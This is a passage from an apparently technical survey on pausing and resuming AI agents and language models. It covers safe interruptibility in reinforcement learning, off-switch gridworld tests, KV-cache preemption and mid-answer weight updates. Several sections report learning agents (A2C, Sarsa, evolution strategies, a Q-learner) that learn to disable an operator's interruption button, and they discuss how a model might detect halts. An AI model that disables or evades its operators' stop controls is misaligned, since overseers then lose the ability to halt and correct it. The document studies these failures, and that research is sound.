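This is strong evidence that the model used the number it received and that it had no other source of time to check it against. Siavoshian and colleagues write that the model "does not measure time internally". If the operator halts the model for six hours and the clock keeps counting, the next τ will be 21,600 seconds higher and the model may refresh the stored result. If the software subtracts the halt from τ, the model will reuse the stored result. A GRU that receives only tokens has a recurrent state but would not respond to the halt in either case. The response therefore depends on the clock input, and recurrence is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

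Ordinary text can serve as the clock input too, and it worked better in this experiment. Siavoshian and colleagues trained a version with the elapsed time written in the prompt, and it reached 99% accuracy. Without extra training, the original model scored 37% both with and without the written time, so a model does not necessarily use a clock reading in its context. The ability gained through the hidden channel was also rather narrow. Accuracy was 84% for durations absent from training, but only 51% for questions about usage quotas alone, which had appeared in training only in combination with other rules. All the questions were synthetic, and the experimenters tested only one base model.

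With the hidden clock, a server that loses the cache also needs the old clock readings to rebuild it before it can resume exactly. The cached keys and values come from the vectors that τ adjusts, so they depend on those readings as well as on the weights and tokens.

### Rebuilding a lost recurrent state

Recurrent agents differ from ordinary transformers in what a server must do when it loses their state. *Parallelizing Autoregressive Generation with Variational State Space Models* (Lambrechts, Claes and colleagues, 2024) describes a recurrent model that can resume generation from a saved state without reprocessing the whole sequence. If the server loses that state, the recent text is not enough to recover it, because the state reflects the entire history. Two conversations can end with the same thousand tokens and still have different states, for example because only one of them began with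 an instruction never to edit `auth.ts`.

A server also cannot undo the last few updates to a recurrent state. Suppose the operator halts an agent halfway through a tool call and wants it to resume from just before the call. If the model uses only a KV cache, the server drops the latest entries. For a hybrid model, the server also needs a copy of the recurrent state saved at that point. *HiState* (2026) points out that without an earlier copy, the server must reprocess the whole matching text, even if the KV cache survives.

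Servers keep few such copies because they are large. In the Nemotron work, one stored Mamba state took up at least as much memory as the attention cache for about 4,000 tokens. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (2026) therefore proposes storing the state at a few chosen positions and recomputing the rest when necessary. The serving program vLLM instead stores it at regular intervals, every 528 tokens for the hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B, according to *FrontierReplay* (2026). In the example of the agent halted after token 412 of its answer, the last such position in the 20,000-token prompt is token 19,536. If the server lost the current state but kept that copy, it would have to replay 875 tokens. Without any copy, it would have to replay all 20,411 tokens the network had processed.

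A full replay with the same arithmetic restores the old state exactly, but shortcuts may not. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) proposes rebuilding the state by replaying only the last part of the text, so the rebuilt state would lack any influence from the omitted tokens. To speed up training of her second model, Aviss replaced the token-by-token recurrence with an approximation that processes all tokens in parallel. She compared the two at 92 positions. Inside the network, the difference grew to 32% of the recurrent signal, but the most probable next token was the same at all 92. A server that used this approximation to rebuild a lost state could leave a large difference inside the network that hardly affected the text.

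A saved state can also become unsuitable if the weights change while it is in storage. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this problem in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using recurrent agents that learned to play Atari games from stored experience. Because the weights kept changing during training, a stored state might come from an older version of the network than the one that later used it. They called this "recurrent state staleness" and used their experiments to develop a better training method. Their agent, R2D2, quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 games. Staleness comes from weight updates rather than elapsed time, so the stored states would fit the network just as well after a week's break in training. A deployed agent would have the same problem if its developer updated the weights during a pause and then loaded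 the old state.

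## Agents that keep learning while they act

The Atari agents' weights changed during training, but an agent with online learning keeps updating its weights as it works. If it learns from what happens during an interruption, those updates stay in its weights and can affect every later task.

Safety researchers use "interruption" to mean more than pausing an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts an agent as interruptible if operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions at any point and the agent cannot tamper with the controls. The theory of learning agents deals mostly with redirecting an agent or holding it in place while time in its task keeps passing, so its results do not directly apply to a six-hour halt in which the agent does nothing and receives nothing.

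### Two learning rules and a corridor

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. The table has the role that weights have in a neural network. After each step, the program moves one entry towards a target:

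Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α · target

- Q-learning: target = r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)
- Sarsa: target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next

Here α is the learning rate, and γ is a discount that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a corridor, for a reward of 1, or by a longer route, for a reward of 0.7. On half of the corridor trips, an operator takes control at the midpoint and makes the robot turn back, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. The discount factor γ is 1.

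Sarsa and Q-learning learn the same values for the two actions at the halfway point, 1 for going forward and 0 for turning back, but different values for entering the corridor. Suppose the operator steps in on the second and third of four trips. Sarsa's targets for entering are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Q-learning uses the higher of the two halfway values whichever action the robot takes next, so its target is 1 on every trip. The longer route is worth 0.7, so the robot learns to take it under Sarsa but keeps using the corridor under Q-learning.

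The Sarsa robot gets more reward, 0.7 per trip compared with an average of 0.5, but it has learned to stay away from the one place where the operator can turn it back. If it could disable the operator's control for a penalty of less than 0.3, that would be the better choice by the same calculation.

Sarsa's table thus contains a trace of the interruptions. After enough trips, the robot's choice of route depends on whether it has been interrupted, which amounts to detection. But the robot has detected only that the corridor often yields no reward. A door that jammed on half of the trips would produce the same value of 0.5.

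Suppose the operator freezes the robot and the corridor for six hours, then lets them continue. The next recorded step goes from the halfway point to the goal and brings a reward of 1, as it would have without the freeze. Both rules change the table only when a step is complete, and neither has a term for the time between steps. The freeze adds no step, so the agent learns nothing from it. In the original example, Sarsa learned from a step on which the robot turned back and from the reward it then missed.

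### Safely interruptible agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how to keep a learning agent from adapting to its operator's interventions. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

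Their solution starts with how to describe an interruption. They treat it as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour and not as an event in its environment. During an interruption the agent follows an interruption policy, π^INT, which might make it stop moving or step back from a cliff. At other times it follows its own policy, π. The resulting behaviour is

INT(π)(a | h) = θ I(h) π^INT(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h)

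where h is the history so far, I(h) is a number from 0 to 1 that indicates whether an interruption is due, and θ is the probability that the agent then complies.

An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy becomes optimal in the long run for the task without further interruptions, even though interruptions have shaped its history. For every I and π^INT, there must be some schedule of θ rising towards 1 under which this holds. At each point in the history, the agent can expect some reward from its own policy, and the difference between that and the expected reward of the best possible policy must shrink to zero over time.

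Q-learning passes under certain conditions. The environment must have bounded rewards and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The learning rate must fall at a suitable speed. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while gradually exploring less at random. If the operator always turned the robot back in the corridor, for example, the robot would never learn that going forward gives a reward of 1.

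This last condition is why θ has to stay below 1 for so long. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the schedule θ = 1 − 1/log t is sufficient, where t counts steps. With that schedule, an agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. An operator who needs an emergency stop could hardly accept this, although faster schedules may work when interruptions are rare.

Sarsa fails because its target includes the action the operator forced. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing a′ from the agent's own policy, even if the agent did something else. In the corridor, once the robot's own policy is to go forward at the halfway point, the target for entering is 1 on every trip. They also prove a weaker version of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run that agent, so the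 proof mainly shows that greater intelligence does not by itself rule out the property.

These results concern the long run. At any finite time, an interrupted Q-learner will usually have a different table from an uninterrupted one, because the interruptions changed which states it visited and how often. A safely interruptible agent can therefore still carry traces of an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the approach works for policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly. They also leave open the case of scheduled interruptions, such as one hour every night at 2 a.m. They would want the agent to plan for these so that its current work suffers as little as possible, which is the opposite of learning as if no interruption would come.

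### The off-switch tests

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this property. An agent moves through a grid towards a goal worth 50 points and loses one point per step. Its path passes through a cell where an interruption has a 50% chance of holding it in place until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. The agent keeps losing a point per step while it waits. It can avoid being interrupted by first taking a detour to a button that disables the interruption.

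They trained two neural-network agents for a million steps each. A2C, which learns from the results of its current policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruption, as the theory predicts. They repeated the training with 20 random seeds but dropped the worst quarter of the runs, so the results cover only runs in which training went fairly well. They did not run Sarsa on this test.

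Rainbow's result depended on which move the program recorded. When the interruption replaced the agent's chosen move, "left", with "up", the program had to record "up", and Leike and colleagues changed their software to make sure that it did. In the corridor example, if the program recorded "forward" on trips when the operator turned the robot back, going forward would seem to earn a reward of 1 on half the trips and 0 on the rest. Q-learning would then also value the corridor at 0.5 and choose the longer route.

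*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested more algorithms on the same off-switch grid, with 15 training runs for each. The table adds these results to those for A2C and Rainbow.

| Algorithm | Disables the interruption? |
|---|---|
| A2C | Yes |
| Rainbow, recording the executed action | No |
| Q-learning | No |
| Sarsa, using the action it actually takes next | Yes |
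| Sarsa, drawing the next action from its own policy | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes |

The modified Sarsa's result is less clear than it looks in the table, because the agent's tendency to disable the switch rose again near the end. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to unstable training. An evolution strategy tries variations of a policy and keeps those that get the most reward, so it responds to anything that reduces reward, including interruptions.

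Such results depend on whether the quantity an algorithm estimates includes the effect of the interruptions. People often explain them instead by whether the algorithm learns "on-policy", from the behaviour it currently follows, or "off-policy". Langlois and Everitt reject this explanation because the two versions of Sarsa behave differently even though both are on-policy.

An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions, including interruptions, also ignores damage to its ability to act. In a second test, the agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its moves became random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that disabled the switch avoided it. Langlois and Everitt note that designers can sometimes make an agent pass both tests by deciding, for each kind of change, whether to record it as a different action or as an effect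 of the environment.

### Several learners at once

Interrupting one agent can also affect what another agent learns. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car may therefore learn to follow too closely, even though Bob never interrupts it.

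Several learners that adapt to each other may never settle on a best policy, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the long-run definition with one about single updates. It requires that, given the current tables, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new table does not depend on how often operators interrupt. It also requires the agents to keep exploring.

Q-learning passes if every agent observes the actions of all the others, but fails if each agent observes only its own. The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. The second agent prefers 1, and its operator sometimes forces it to choose 1. It therefore chooses 0 only when it explores and is not interrupted, which happens with probability (ε/2)(1 − θ), where ε is the exploration rate and θ is the probability of an interruption. If ε is 0.2, this probability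 is 10% without interruptions and 5% if the operator intervenes half the time. Interruptions therefore lower the value that the first agent learns for choosing 0.

The remedy is to signal every agent when any agent is interrupted and to leave those steps out of training. The learning program must therefore be told about interruptions to keep their effects out of the values it learns. Leaving out these steps is safe only under the paper's assumption that an interruption affects the choice of action but not its outcome. If operators intervened only after bad outcomes, deleting those steps would make the environment look better than it is. The proofs also cover only agents that store their values in tables. A neural network could overfit to the states into which interruptions push it. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave that problem to later work.

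### Moving the learner into a simulation

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes hiding the loss of reward from the learner. When an operator presses the stop button, the software disconnects the agent from its robot body and connects it to a simulation of the same surroundings. The agent continues its task in the simulation and keeps receiving reward while the operator moves the robot out of danger.

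Returning control to the agent is harder, because the robot may be far from its work. If the agent resumed control right away, it would lose reward on the way back and could learn from the loss. So the software makes a copy of the agent. The copy steers the real robot with its learning switched off, while the original keeps learning in the simulation. Once the robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has observed, the software deletes the copy and reconnects the original to the robot.

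The experiment used a Q-learning agent on a small grid, where it earned 10 points per step in one cell and lost one point per step elsewhere. The agent trained for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each. A simulated person regularly pressed the button, which the agent could disable.

- Without interruptions, the agent earned 9,967 points per trial.
- When interruptions began only after training, it earned 5,655 and never disabled the button.
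- When they occurred during training, it learned to disable the button and earned 9,945.
- With the simulation and the gradual return, it earned 9,967 by its own count and left the button alone. It spent 263 steps of each trial away from the rewarding cell in reality.
- With the simulation but an immediate return, it earned 9,758. It left the button alone here, but in a slightly different layout it always disabled it.

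The third result seems to contradict the theory, which says that Q-learning is safely interruptible. The likely explanation is again how the interruptions are recorded. If the operator moves the robot and the learner records this as a change in its surroundings rather than as its own action, the guarantee does not apply.

Riedl and Harrison do not prove that their method works in general. It requires a simulation that the agent cannot tell from reality, which is easy to build for a grid and much harder for a robot with cameras. The learned policy must be good enough to bring the robot back, and the agent must be unable to inspect or alter the software that switches its connections. The method also leaves a trace, because the agent keeps learning from simulated steps it would not otherwise have taken. If an operator can freeze both the agent and its surroundings, the agent loses no reward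 that the method would need to hide.

### Four routes to a trace

Forced actions are the clearest route by which an interruption can affect an agent's state. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied them in simulated drones in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. A safety system or pilot took over the steering for 10 or 20 steps while the drone's network continued to receive observations and update its recurrent state. Afterwards, less information about the task could be read from that state than in matched flights without an override, and the drone was more likely to collide. The researchers also put the state from an interrupted flight into a replay of an uninterrupted one, to separate the effect of the changed state from that of being in a different place.

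During training, the part of the network that chooses actions does not learn from overridden steps. The part that predicts future reward does, so overrides still affect the weights. The redesigned networks also receive a flag indicating that someone replaced the previous action. The best of them had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the ordinary recurrent network. These agents can respond to an override because their designers report it as an input.

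An agent can also lose reward without anyone forcing its actions. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on tasks with a two-hour limit, and a server halts one run for six hours. If the timer keeps running, the task fails and earns a reward of 0. The training program then makes the agent's preceding actions less likely, perhaps including a sensible decision to read `auth.ts`. The halt has changed the weights, but they contain no information about why the run was halted. If the developer stops the timer during the halt, the run can finish normally and the weights don't change in this way.

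A third possibility is that the agent misses data that arrives during the pause. Suppose an agent estimates how often a company's software tests fail, and each new result moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 1 for a failure or 0 for a pass. The estimate is 0.20 when a six-hour pause begins, and ten tests run during the pause, all of which fail. An agent that had kept running would now have an estimate of 0.72, while the paused agent still has 0.20. If both then receive the same results, the difference shrinks by a tenth with each result, however much time passes between them, and is about 0.06 after 20 results.

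The halted agent might respond to the sudden run of failures after it resumes, but a sudden software fault would look the same. An operator can prevent the difference by storing the ten results and presenting them in order before anything else. This works only if the agent's actions would not have changed the results.

An engineer may question the agent during the pause. If the agent's weights are fixed, the engineer can undo the effect by deleting the questions and answers from the context and restoring the old cache. An agent that learns online may also train on the exchange, and deleting the text does not remove its effect on the weights. For example, if ten of the questions ask whether the agent would resist a shutdown, it may be more likely to mention shutdown in later answers, even after the text is deleted. To avoid this, the engineer can question a copy of the agent, or save the weights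 beforehand and restore them afterwards.

Research on language models often uses interruptions that add text. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) treats interruptions as events inserted at chosen points in a model's reasoning text, and leaves for future work the training of models to handle them. Such training would teach a model to respond to the inserted text, but would give it no practice in recognising a halt that adds no text.

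### Networks that learn as they read

Some newer designs for language models update part of their weights while processing text, without any reward. In a test-time training (TTT) layer, a design from 2024, the recurrent state consists of the weights W of a small network. Each token changes them by one training step:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Here ℓ measures how badly the small network predicts one transformed version of the token xₜ from another. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which this error grows fastest, and η sets the step size. The rest of the model's weights stay fixed.

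The update equation has no term for clock time. The weights W have the same role as the hidden state h in a fixed-weight recurrent network, so a server can halt the model between two updates and resume it later from exactly the same state. But the server has to save the updated weights separately for each halted conversation, since they differ between conversations.

The server may also have to save an unfinished update. To run faster, TTT layers group tokens into batches, 16 at a time in the original experiments, and compute all gradients in a batch from the weights at its start. When the model in the example is halted after token 412 of the answer, it has processed 20,411 tokens, which is 1,275 full batches and 11 tokens of the next. The server needs the weights from the end of the last full batch, plus either the 11 gradients or the 11 tokens. If it started a new batch on resuming, it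 would compute later gradients from different weights, and the continuation could differ slightly.

Titans, a design that Google researchers published soon afterwards, adds a kind of momentum. Its memory M changes according to

Sₜ = aₜ Sₜ₋₁ − bₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − cₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The model computes a, b and c from the text. S carries part of each change over to the next step, so a surprising token keeps affecting the memory for a while. Forgetting also happens per token, at a rate set by c. In an invented example, suppose one entry of M is 2.00 and the matching entry of S is 0.30, with a = 0.9, c = 0.01 and a new gradient term of −0.10. The next value of M is 2.15. If the server saved M but lost S, the next value would be 1.88. Resuming exactly therefore requires S as well as the updated weights.

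Nested Learning, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different rates. Some parts might update at every token and others only after hundreds. The timing of updates depends on how much data the model has processed, so a long pause does not bring a slow part any closer to its next update. To resume the agent, the server only has to save each part's weights and its progress towards that update.

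An engineer could change this by tying the slow updates to a clock. If an agent consolidated the day's data into its weights every night at 2 a.m., pausing it from midnight to 6 a.m. would make it miss that night's update, and its weights the next morning would differ from those of an agent that had kept running.

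## Systems that already stop and resume generation

Servers and training systems routinely stop a language model in the middle of an answer and continue it later, for reasons unrelated to oversight. Servers do this when they run out of memory, and developers do it during training to replace the weights. Replacing the weights is a harsher test than a pause alone, because the model that finishes the answer differs slightly from the one that began it.

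### Preemption when memory runs out

Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, fill a server's cache memory fastest. *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Average answers ranged from 1,657 to 13,733 tokens, depending on the model, compared with 314 to 2,173 tokens in two sets of ordinary conversations. Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, needs about 2.4 gigabytes of cache for a context of 10,000 tokens.

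When the memory of the GPUs (the processors that run the model) is full, the server preempts a request, halting one answer so that the others can continue. It can then offload the request's cache, copying it to the machine's main memory and back later. Or it can delete the cache, keep only the tokens, and run a re-prefill, which recomputes the cache from those tokens, when there is room.

Either way, the halted request first has to wait for space. In a small test by Shi and colleagues, more than 98% of the time between a halt and the next new token passed before the server scheduled the reload. The length of a pause therefore depends mostly on other people's requests. A request can also stop again soon after it resumes. In a test with reduced memory, one programming request stopped for 21.5 seconds, produced 28 tokens, and stopped for another 26.3 seconds.

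To measure how long requests stall, the researchers replayed 399 olympiad-level mathematics problems with Qwen3-32B on eight GPUs, at an average of four new requests per second. Half of the answers were longer than 17,089 tokens. The researchers compared their own system, Stint, with three existing setups. The serving program vLLM deleted and recomputed caches, while LMCache and SGLang with HiCache can also restore saved parts of a cache. Each system ran the set three times, and the table gives the longest gap in each request's output.

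| | vLLM, recomputing | LMCache | SGLang with HiCache | Stint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median request | 0.24 s | 0.62 s | 2.31 s | 29.9 s |
| Worst request | 808 s | 840 s | 658 s | 49.3 s |
| Requests with a gap over 1 minute | 23.2% | 23.3% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Requests with a gap over 5 minutes | 15.9% | 16.2% | 15.5% | 0% |

With vLLM, the worst-affected request spent 72% of its lifetime in a single pause. Generation can therefore stop for 13 minutes between two tokens without anyone having decided to pause it. These figures come from long answers under a heavy load and can't be used to estimate the average rate of such pauses in commercial services. When the researchers replayed BurstGPT, a set of shorter requests, at a high rate, the server preempted none of them.

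Stint offloads the whole cache, gives priority to any request that has waited for five seconds, and protects that request until it has produced 64 new tokens. It halted requests 2.7 times as often as vLLM did but never had to recompute a cache, and it produced 12% more tokens per second overall. However, this approach leaves most long answers with a pause of about half a minute.

A server can avoid preemption by admitting fewer requests at a time, but the other requests then wait longer to start. With a limit of 64 requests for each copy of the model, users waited about four minutes on average for the first token, compared with less than a tenth of a second with Stint.

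Stint uses a small network to estimate, from the model's internal vectors, how much of each answer is still to come, and the server halts the request with the most left to write. As a result, 99% of the longest third of answers had a pause of more than ten seconds, compared with 30% of the shortest third. With vLLM, the share was between 21% and 31% for every third. A model that knew Stint's rule could therefore guess from the length of its answer that the server had halted it, but it would again be inferring this from the text, as with the operator's rule about deleted files.

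There is little evidence on whether preemption harms the answers. In the main replay, the servers forced every answer to a fixed length, so nobody checked whether the answers were right. In a separate test on 175 programming tasks, the model ended each answer when it was finished. Over three runs, 304 of 525 programs passed with recomputation, and 308 and 311 passed with two versions of Stint. Shi and colleagues reasonably see neither a gain nor a loss in quality, but all three methods halted requests, so the test has no group of answers that ran without a pause.

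Comparing the texts does not help much either. Only 4 of 1,197 mathematics answers were the same under both vLLM and Stint, although the model always chose the most probable token. The researchers attribute this to changes in which requests the server processes together, which can also affect an answer that the server never pauses.

### Stopping an answer to change the weights

In reinforcement learning for language models, a program scores many answers and a training step adjusts the weights to favour the high-scoring ones. The answers vary in length, and the longest can take up to five times as long to generate as the shortest, according to *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model. If the training step waits for the last answer, many GPUs are mostly idle until it finishes. Several developers therefore stop or briefly pause the unfinished answers while they update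 the weights, then continue generating them with the new weights.

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one such procedure in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026):

1. The same GPUs take turns at generating answers and training. While they generate, the system keeps a steady number of answers in progress and starts new ones as others finish.
2. The system saves the KV cache and the expert routing of each answer as it goes, token by token.
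3. When enough finished answers have accumulated, the system halts all the others. It can do so at any token boundary, so they stop almost at once.
4. The training step uses the finished answers to produce a new checkpoint, which is a new version of the weights.
5. The system loads the checkpoint and reuses the saved caches without a re-prefill. Each halted answer continues with its next token.
6. Once an answer is complete, the system deletes its saved state.

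DeepSeek's model is a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains many small networks and a router picks a few of them for each token. Several checkpoints may each generate part of a long answer, and a newer checkpoint might route the early tokens to different experts. The training step therefore joins the expert choices recorded for each part and reuses them, instead of routing the tokens again with the new weights. It also leaves out tokens generated by weights that are too far out of date.

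The stated aim is that halted answers should "resume as if never stopped". This is a fair description of the work saved, since the system loses no tokens and recomputes no cache. But it can't be literally true of the output, because the tokens after the halt come from different weights, and the proof that a halt leaves no trace assumes that the weights stay the same. DeepSeek reports that generating answers this way is substantially more efficient, but it gives no figure for the gain and no measurement of how resumed answers differ from uninterrupted ones.

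The same machinery also lets a training job release its GPUs when the cluster scheduler reassigns them to other work. If the job halts between two training steps, the same weights finish the answer. The halt is then an ordinary pause, and the proof applies again if the cache is restored exactly.

### Keeping the old cache or rebuilding it

After the weights change from W to W′, the server can either keep the saved cache g(W, x₁, …, xₜ), which holds the keys and values that the old weights computed from the text, or run a re-prefill with the new weights to get g(W′, x₁, …, xₜ). This choice does not arise in an ordinary pause, where the weights stay the same.

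The weights might, for example, change after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens of an answer (invented figures). If the server keeps the cache, token 3,001 attends to keys and values from three older versions of the model. If the server rebuilds the cache after each change, the current version computes all the keys and values, and the model is in the same state as if it had received the first 3,000 tokens as a prompt. The older versions then affect that state only through the tokens they chose.

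A kept cache is thus a clear trace of the change, and the model uses it at every later step. As with the Atari agents' stale states, the size of the mismatch depends on how much the weights have changed, not on how long the halt lasted.

Four of the developers, including DeepSeek and Mistral, keep the cache. Mistral's system sends new weights to the generating GPUs in less than five seconds, sometimes several times during one answer. *Magistral* calls the old keys and values "slightly outdated" and reports that recomputing them was unnecessary, but gives no figures for the comparison. *Motif 3* (2026), a report by Motif Technologies, describes a brief pause at a common boundary, during which all requests and their caches stay in memory. Motif's training data may lag behind the current weights by at most one training step.

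*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether to keep or recompute the cache. Its system updates the weights after every training step while answers are in progress, and generation pauses only to receive the new weights. To measure the effect of keeping the old cache, the researchers saved the weights after each step of a training run. They then had the model generate texts of up to 2,048 tokens, switching to the next saved weights after the first 128 tokens and every 64 tokens after that. They repeated the test with a cache that they recomputed after each switch.

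They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two models give every next token the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. They compared the mixed sequence of versions with the newest version alone, starting from three points in training. The mixture stayed close to the newest version, and keeping the old cache made the divergence only slightly higher than recomputing it did. Text written entirely by an older version diverged more, and the divergence grew with the version's age.

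This is reassuring for engineers, but "slightly higher" still means there was a measured difference. If it is more than sampling noise, an observer could find it by comparing the two sets of probabilities, but the model can't make that comparison because it again has only one cache. The experiment also covered only fairly short texts and one 7-billion-parameter model, and each switch was only one training step.

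*KV4-RL* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds the cache when the weights change. It keeps the tokens of each unfinished answer and runs a re-prefill with the new weights before generation continues. The paper says the old caches "cannot be reused" because they come from the earlier weights, but "cannot" is too strong, since at least four other systems do reuse them. Rebuilding is a choice that gives a cleaner state but takes extra computation. Piché and colleagues themselves recommend it to anyone worried about the old cache, though they note that it slows generation.

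### Speed, accuracy and the correction in training

Piché and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on 17,000 mathematics problems with 128 GPUs. It reached the same average reward about twice as fast as it did in a conventional setup, which alternates between generation and training. This speedup is partly an estimate, because they measured the conventional setup on fewer machines and scaled up the result.

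The comparison by number of answers is more informative about halts. After training on the same number of answers, the model earned the same reward with mid-answer weight updates as with the conventional method. The exception was that the conventional method became slower and unstable when it made 32 training steps on each batch of answers. In a longer run, the model trained with mid-answer updates solved 84.6% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test, and 19.8% of the 2024 AIME problems. Open Reasoner Zero, an earlier model that started from the same base, had solved about 82% and 20%.

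These results include a correction that the training step makes for tokens from older weights. It multiplies the effect of each token by the ratio

(probability under the current weights) / (probability when the token was written)

A token that had a probability of 0.2 when the model wrote it, and would have 0.3 now, counts 1.5 times as much. Piché and colleagues cap this ratio at 5, and *Motif 3* keeps it between 0.2 and 5. *Magistral* suggests that such corrections may be why an old cache does no harm. If so, the good scores show only that training can compensate for the change in mid-answer, not that the change has no effect on the text. An agent in use has no such correction. If an operator changed its weights during a pause and kept the cache, the agent would have to work with the mismatch.

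Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Li2SAO* that, even in training, changing the weights partway through an answer can destabilise learning. Their system nevertheless pauses unfinished answers for each update, resumes them with the latest weights, and discards answers that are too far out of date. The two training methods they compare first both run on this system, so the comparison can't show how much instability the pauses cause.

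A system can also save time without halting generation. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets answers finish. It predicts how long each answer will be, generates answers of similar length together, and runs training in parallel. This cut the time per training iteration by up to 62.5% compared with verl, a widely used training program, though the scheduling itself accounted for only 10.9% in a test within their own system. The paper contrasts this approach with AReaL, which interrupts generation when the weights change. A large speedup therefore doesn't show that a system halts its answers, or how halting affects them.

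### Good scores and undetected halts

The reports are strong evidence that generation can be halted and resumed without serious damage to the answer. Answers resume after minutes in which no token is generated and after several changes of weights, and the models trained this way do about as well as comparable ones. If halts seriously damaged answers, the damage would probably have shown up in the training reward.

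The models may still detect the halts. In training, the reward depends on whether the answer is right, so a model that detected every halt would score the same as one that detected none, provided both answered correctly. None of these developers reports asking a model whether it had been interrupted, or searching its internal vectors for signs of a halt.

These systems already have most of what a test of pause detection would need. The servers can log the exact token at which each halt occurs, and Stint has a small network that reads the model's internal vectors during generation. An engineer could train a similar network to predict whether a request has just resumed after a pause. The engineer would have to match the paused and unpaused answers for length, because Stint halts long answers far more often than short ones, and a network that only recognised long answers would seem to detect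 pauses. In the training systems, the engineer would also need answers that stopped for just as long without a change of weights. Otherwise the network might respond to the mismatch between the old cache and the new weights instead of the halt.

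## Measured differences between resumed and uninterrupted runs

A server that has kept the KV cache can resume a halted answer exactly. If it deleted the cache to free memory, it has to rebuild it with a re-prefill, and the new values almost always differ slightly from the old ones. The weights and tokens are the same, so the differences come from rounding. Several experiments have measured how large this trace of the pause is and how often it changes the text.

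### Why a rebuilt cache differs

Computers store most numbers with a limited count of significant digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, gives this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰, so it is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1.

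A forward pass consists largely of long sums. Kernels, the programs that compute these sums on a GPU, order the additions to keep all the GPU's cores busy. Each core can compute a whole sum by itself when there are many tokens to process, but when there is only one, the kernel may split a sum of 100 numbers into five groups of 20 and then add the five results. A re-prefill after token 412 processes the prompt and the answer together instead of token by token, so many of the additions happen in a different order.

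Other people's requests have a similar effect, because servers process several requests in one batch and kernels adapt to its size. Common kernels are not batch-invariant, meaning that their result for one request can change with the size of the batch. According to Thinking Machines Lab, this is the main reason commercial services can give different answers to the same request even when the software always picks the most probable token. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got identical bits every time, which it cites as evidence against the popular explanation that the order of addition depends on which core finishes first.

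Most kernels, but not all, give the same result when a single request is repeated with nothing else in the batch. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that the default attention kernel on one type of GPU gave different results under these conditions. At the 280th step, one token's score was 24.5 instead of 24.625, so a different token scored highest. The runs became identical once they switched that kernel off. On such a server, two runs can differ even if neither is paused and nobody else is using the machine.

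### Kept and rebuilt caches compared

Lorup (2026) most directly measured what a lost cache changes, in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*. Lorup ran a modified 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 200 difficult science questions. The model writes three separate lines of reasoning, merges them and gives an answer. At the start of the merge, Lorup continued each run once from the cache built up during generation and once from a new cache made by a single prefill of the same tokens. The software always chose the most probable token. As a control, Lorup also continued from a duplicate of each cache, which always gave the same text as the original.

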